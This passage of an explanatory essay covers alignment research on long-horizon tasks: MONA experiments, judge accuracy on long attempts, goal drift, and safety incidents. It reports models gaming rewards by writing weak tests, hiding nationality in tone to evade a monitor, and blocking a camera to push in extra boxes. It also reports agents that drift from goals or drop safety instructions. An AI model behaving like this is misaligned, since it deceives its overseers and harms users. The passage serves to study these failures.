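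The same thing happened in a programming experiment. A language model wrote test cases for a problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but better code, although both methods used the same step rewards.

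In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

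The third experiment allowed longer plans. On a small grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. If the agent blocked the camera first, it could push in a second box. Each box earned 1 and each move subtracted 0.01, so the second box raised the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the result using data the original team had released for a neural network version. With ordinary training the agent cheated 91.5% of the time, and with MONA it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

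Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps training took into account. Including more steps made cheating more common. When they added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed, but even with a lot of noise there was a setting where it did the job without cheating.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and the outcome served as approval. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer who predicts how useful a step will be, without seeing what follows, is among the safest. A prediction market is riskier, since traders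 might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high reward. An overseer who waits for the real outcome depends on it most, which makes the training ordinary reinforcement learning again.

This conflicts with the shopping experiments in *RLHS*, where showing judges a simulated outcome made chatbots more honest. The two methods address different faults. A false claim about a television is a single step that wins approval immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent this kind of hack. Judging in hindsight exposes the false claim, but it also rewards plans whose outcomes look good even if nobody understands how they were achieved. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining foresight with other methods that help judges evaluate single steps. For a language course in 2026, misleading advice seems the more pressing danger, which favours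 hindsight.

MONA's protection requires that approval not depend on the observed results of the agent's own action. An overseer can presumably still learn from other past results, such as how students did on courses that human advisers recommended. Without such evidence, MONA passes on every error in the overseer's predictions, as process rewards do.

Carlsmith raises a related problem with rewarding short-horizon behaviour for its expected long-run results. An overseer might correctly judge that a plan will make a company successful in three years, but be unable to tell whether it will also harm other people. Someone looking back after three years could tell. Training on the overseer's forecasts would therefore reward a model that ignores such harm as much as one that avoids it. A model might also learn to optimize the overseer's assessments instead of the results she cares about.

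The method has other drawbacks. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The steps must also be small enough for the overseer to evaluate, because a large step can contain a whole scheme. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because developers could probably detect and correct cheating by those systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval itself.

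All three experiments used overseers that the researchers had designed for a narrow task. Heath replaced the perfect overseer on the grid with one that had learned to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or of cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have needed more training. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so the run is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

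### What text teaches about later consequences

The overseer, or the assistant itself, can use what language models have read about long periods of time. Models learn by predicting the next word, which is about as short as a task can be, but their training text describes marriages, careers and wars from beginning to end. A model has probably read thousands of accounts by people who gave up a language course and explained why. It can use them to predict what might go wrong for the student in her fifth month, even though no training episode lasted five months.

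Participants in another online debate disagreed about how much this helps. One argued that training requires so many small adjustments that developers must use feedback they can compute quickly, which works against long-term goals. Another agreed that this would hold back complex skills that a model can learn only through long experience, but argued that one that already understands long-run effects could quickly learn to pursue them. On this view, most planning consists of short mental steps, even when the question is about the distant future.

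A developer needs fewer delayed labels if a model can already predict consequences, but that ability doesn't make the model act for the user's benefit. In the shopping experiments, the chatbots were given the televisions' features and still misled people, because training had rewarded it.

Skills learned on short tasks can also help with long ones. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a task succeeds only if every step is right. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step task once in about 1,250 attempts, so it is rewarded too rarely to learn much. It completes a 5-step task 17% of the time. If practice on short tasks raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it completes the 20-step task in 36% of attempts and can learn from those successes. In this model, training on gradually longer tasks takes exponentially fewer attempts than training on full-length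 tasks from the start.

That argument works because the short task is part of the long one, and a program can check the answer at every length. Preferences don't always have this structure. A student can enjoy her first week of Portuguese and still not be glad she spent a year on it, because her judgment of the year isn't a sum of how pleasant each week was.

### Judging longer attempts

Several teams have measured how well AI judges perform as the behaviour they judge gets longer. A reward model that can't follow a long attempt will judge it poorly, though length is not the same as horizon. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the better attempt in each of 1,171 pairs, all made by agents that use tools such as search or booking systems. The best judge averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

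Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (word pieces) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. No single attempt exceeded about 30,000 tokens, so the results above 32,000 must come from judges that read both attempts together, and probably from few pairs. Reward models that scored each attempt separately declined more smoothly, so some of the drop seems to come from how much text a judge has to read at once.

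Judges also differed in how much accuracy they lost on harder tasks. On planning tasks with several turns, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 64% on the easy set to 46% on the hard set, whose attempts were about twice as long. Qwen-Plus, another language model, scored between 68% and 69% on both. The hard set had only 73 pairs, so each score on it could be off by about 11 points.

Judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of an attempt if many good turns came before it. When a user changed her request midway, weak judges tended to reward an agent for completing the original plan. An assistant trained by such a judge would keep booking evening lessons after the student had asked for mornings. Both errors would matter more over a year, because the user has more time to change her mind and a violation can come after many more good turns.

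Other tests found similar declines. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges were 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate about individual steps in the longest quarter of attempts, and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. A version of Google's Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable, while the version that did not reason got much worse. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), which tests how reward models judge a system's handling of its memory, also found lower accuracy on longer attempts. If more reasoning restores most of the lost accuracy, the decline is due to the limits of particular judges rather than to long tasks themselves.

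### Keeping a goal over a long task

An assistant can also drift from the goal it started with. *Technical Report* (2025) studied this drift in agents over more than 100,000 tokens. All of them drifted further from their instructions in long settings where they had to adapt and faced pressure toward another goal. The researchers found signs that the agents increasingly copied patterns from their own recent history.

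*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents kept to their goals much more reliably. When told to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund, they did so even under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the wrong direction. The inherited history caused more drift than the pressure did, which suggests that long tasks are risky partly because they leave more time for early mistakes to shape later decisions.

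Agents also fail unpredictably on long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's memory was. The survey also describes agents that lose safety instructions when they shorten their history to save space, because instructions that haven't come up for a while look irrelevant to the task.

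Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Suppose a student needs four lessons a week. If an assistant always books two, its error is all bias. An assistant that books two in half of its runs and six in the other half is right on average, so its error is all variance, but the student experiences only one run and still gets the wrong number of lessons. In every task and leading model measured, the share of error due to variance grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Failures therefore became less consistent as attempts got longer, though variance did not necessarily account for most of the error.

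Training on longer examples helps up to a point. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on examples of computer tasks of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest examples gave up too early, while those trained on the longest kept working on tasks they had already solved and sometimes broke a working solution. On one simple task, the agent trained on the longest examples succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, and one trained on examples half as long succeeded in 5. Eight attempts are too few to establish that difference, but the agent trained on the longest examples also tended to keep working after solving the task across the full set of tests.

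OpenAI met similar problems in practice, and reported in 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents. It rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, because a series of individually permissible actions can still cause harm. It also turned the incidents into tests, and found that a model that did better on them behaved more safely in real use. The company concluded that tests should be as long as the tasks people give the model.

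All these tasks last hours or days at most, and hardly any of them involve a person's preferences about her own life. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that most alignment methods have been tried only on fairly short tasks with a clear endpoint. To preserve an objective over a long task, it considers splitting the objective into smaller ones and having the agent regularly review its own course. It found no benchmark in the literature it cites that measures whether either method works over hours or days.

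A direct test of Christiano's and Ngo's question would have to vary horizon and measurability separately. A developer could train one language tutor on quiz scores from the first week and another on students' ratings of how respectfully it treated them, then check both tutors in the first week and after six months. Checking respect would require careful interviews with students, because the second tutor was trained on their ratings. If the longer horizon causes the problem, both tutors should do well in the first week and worse after six months. If poor measurement causes it, students interviewed in the first week should already report that the second tutor treats them disrespectfully.
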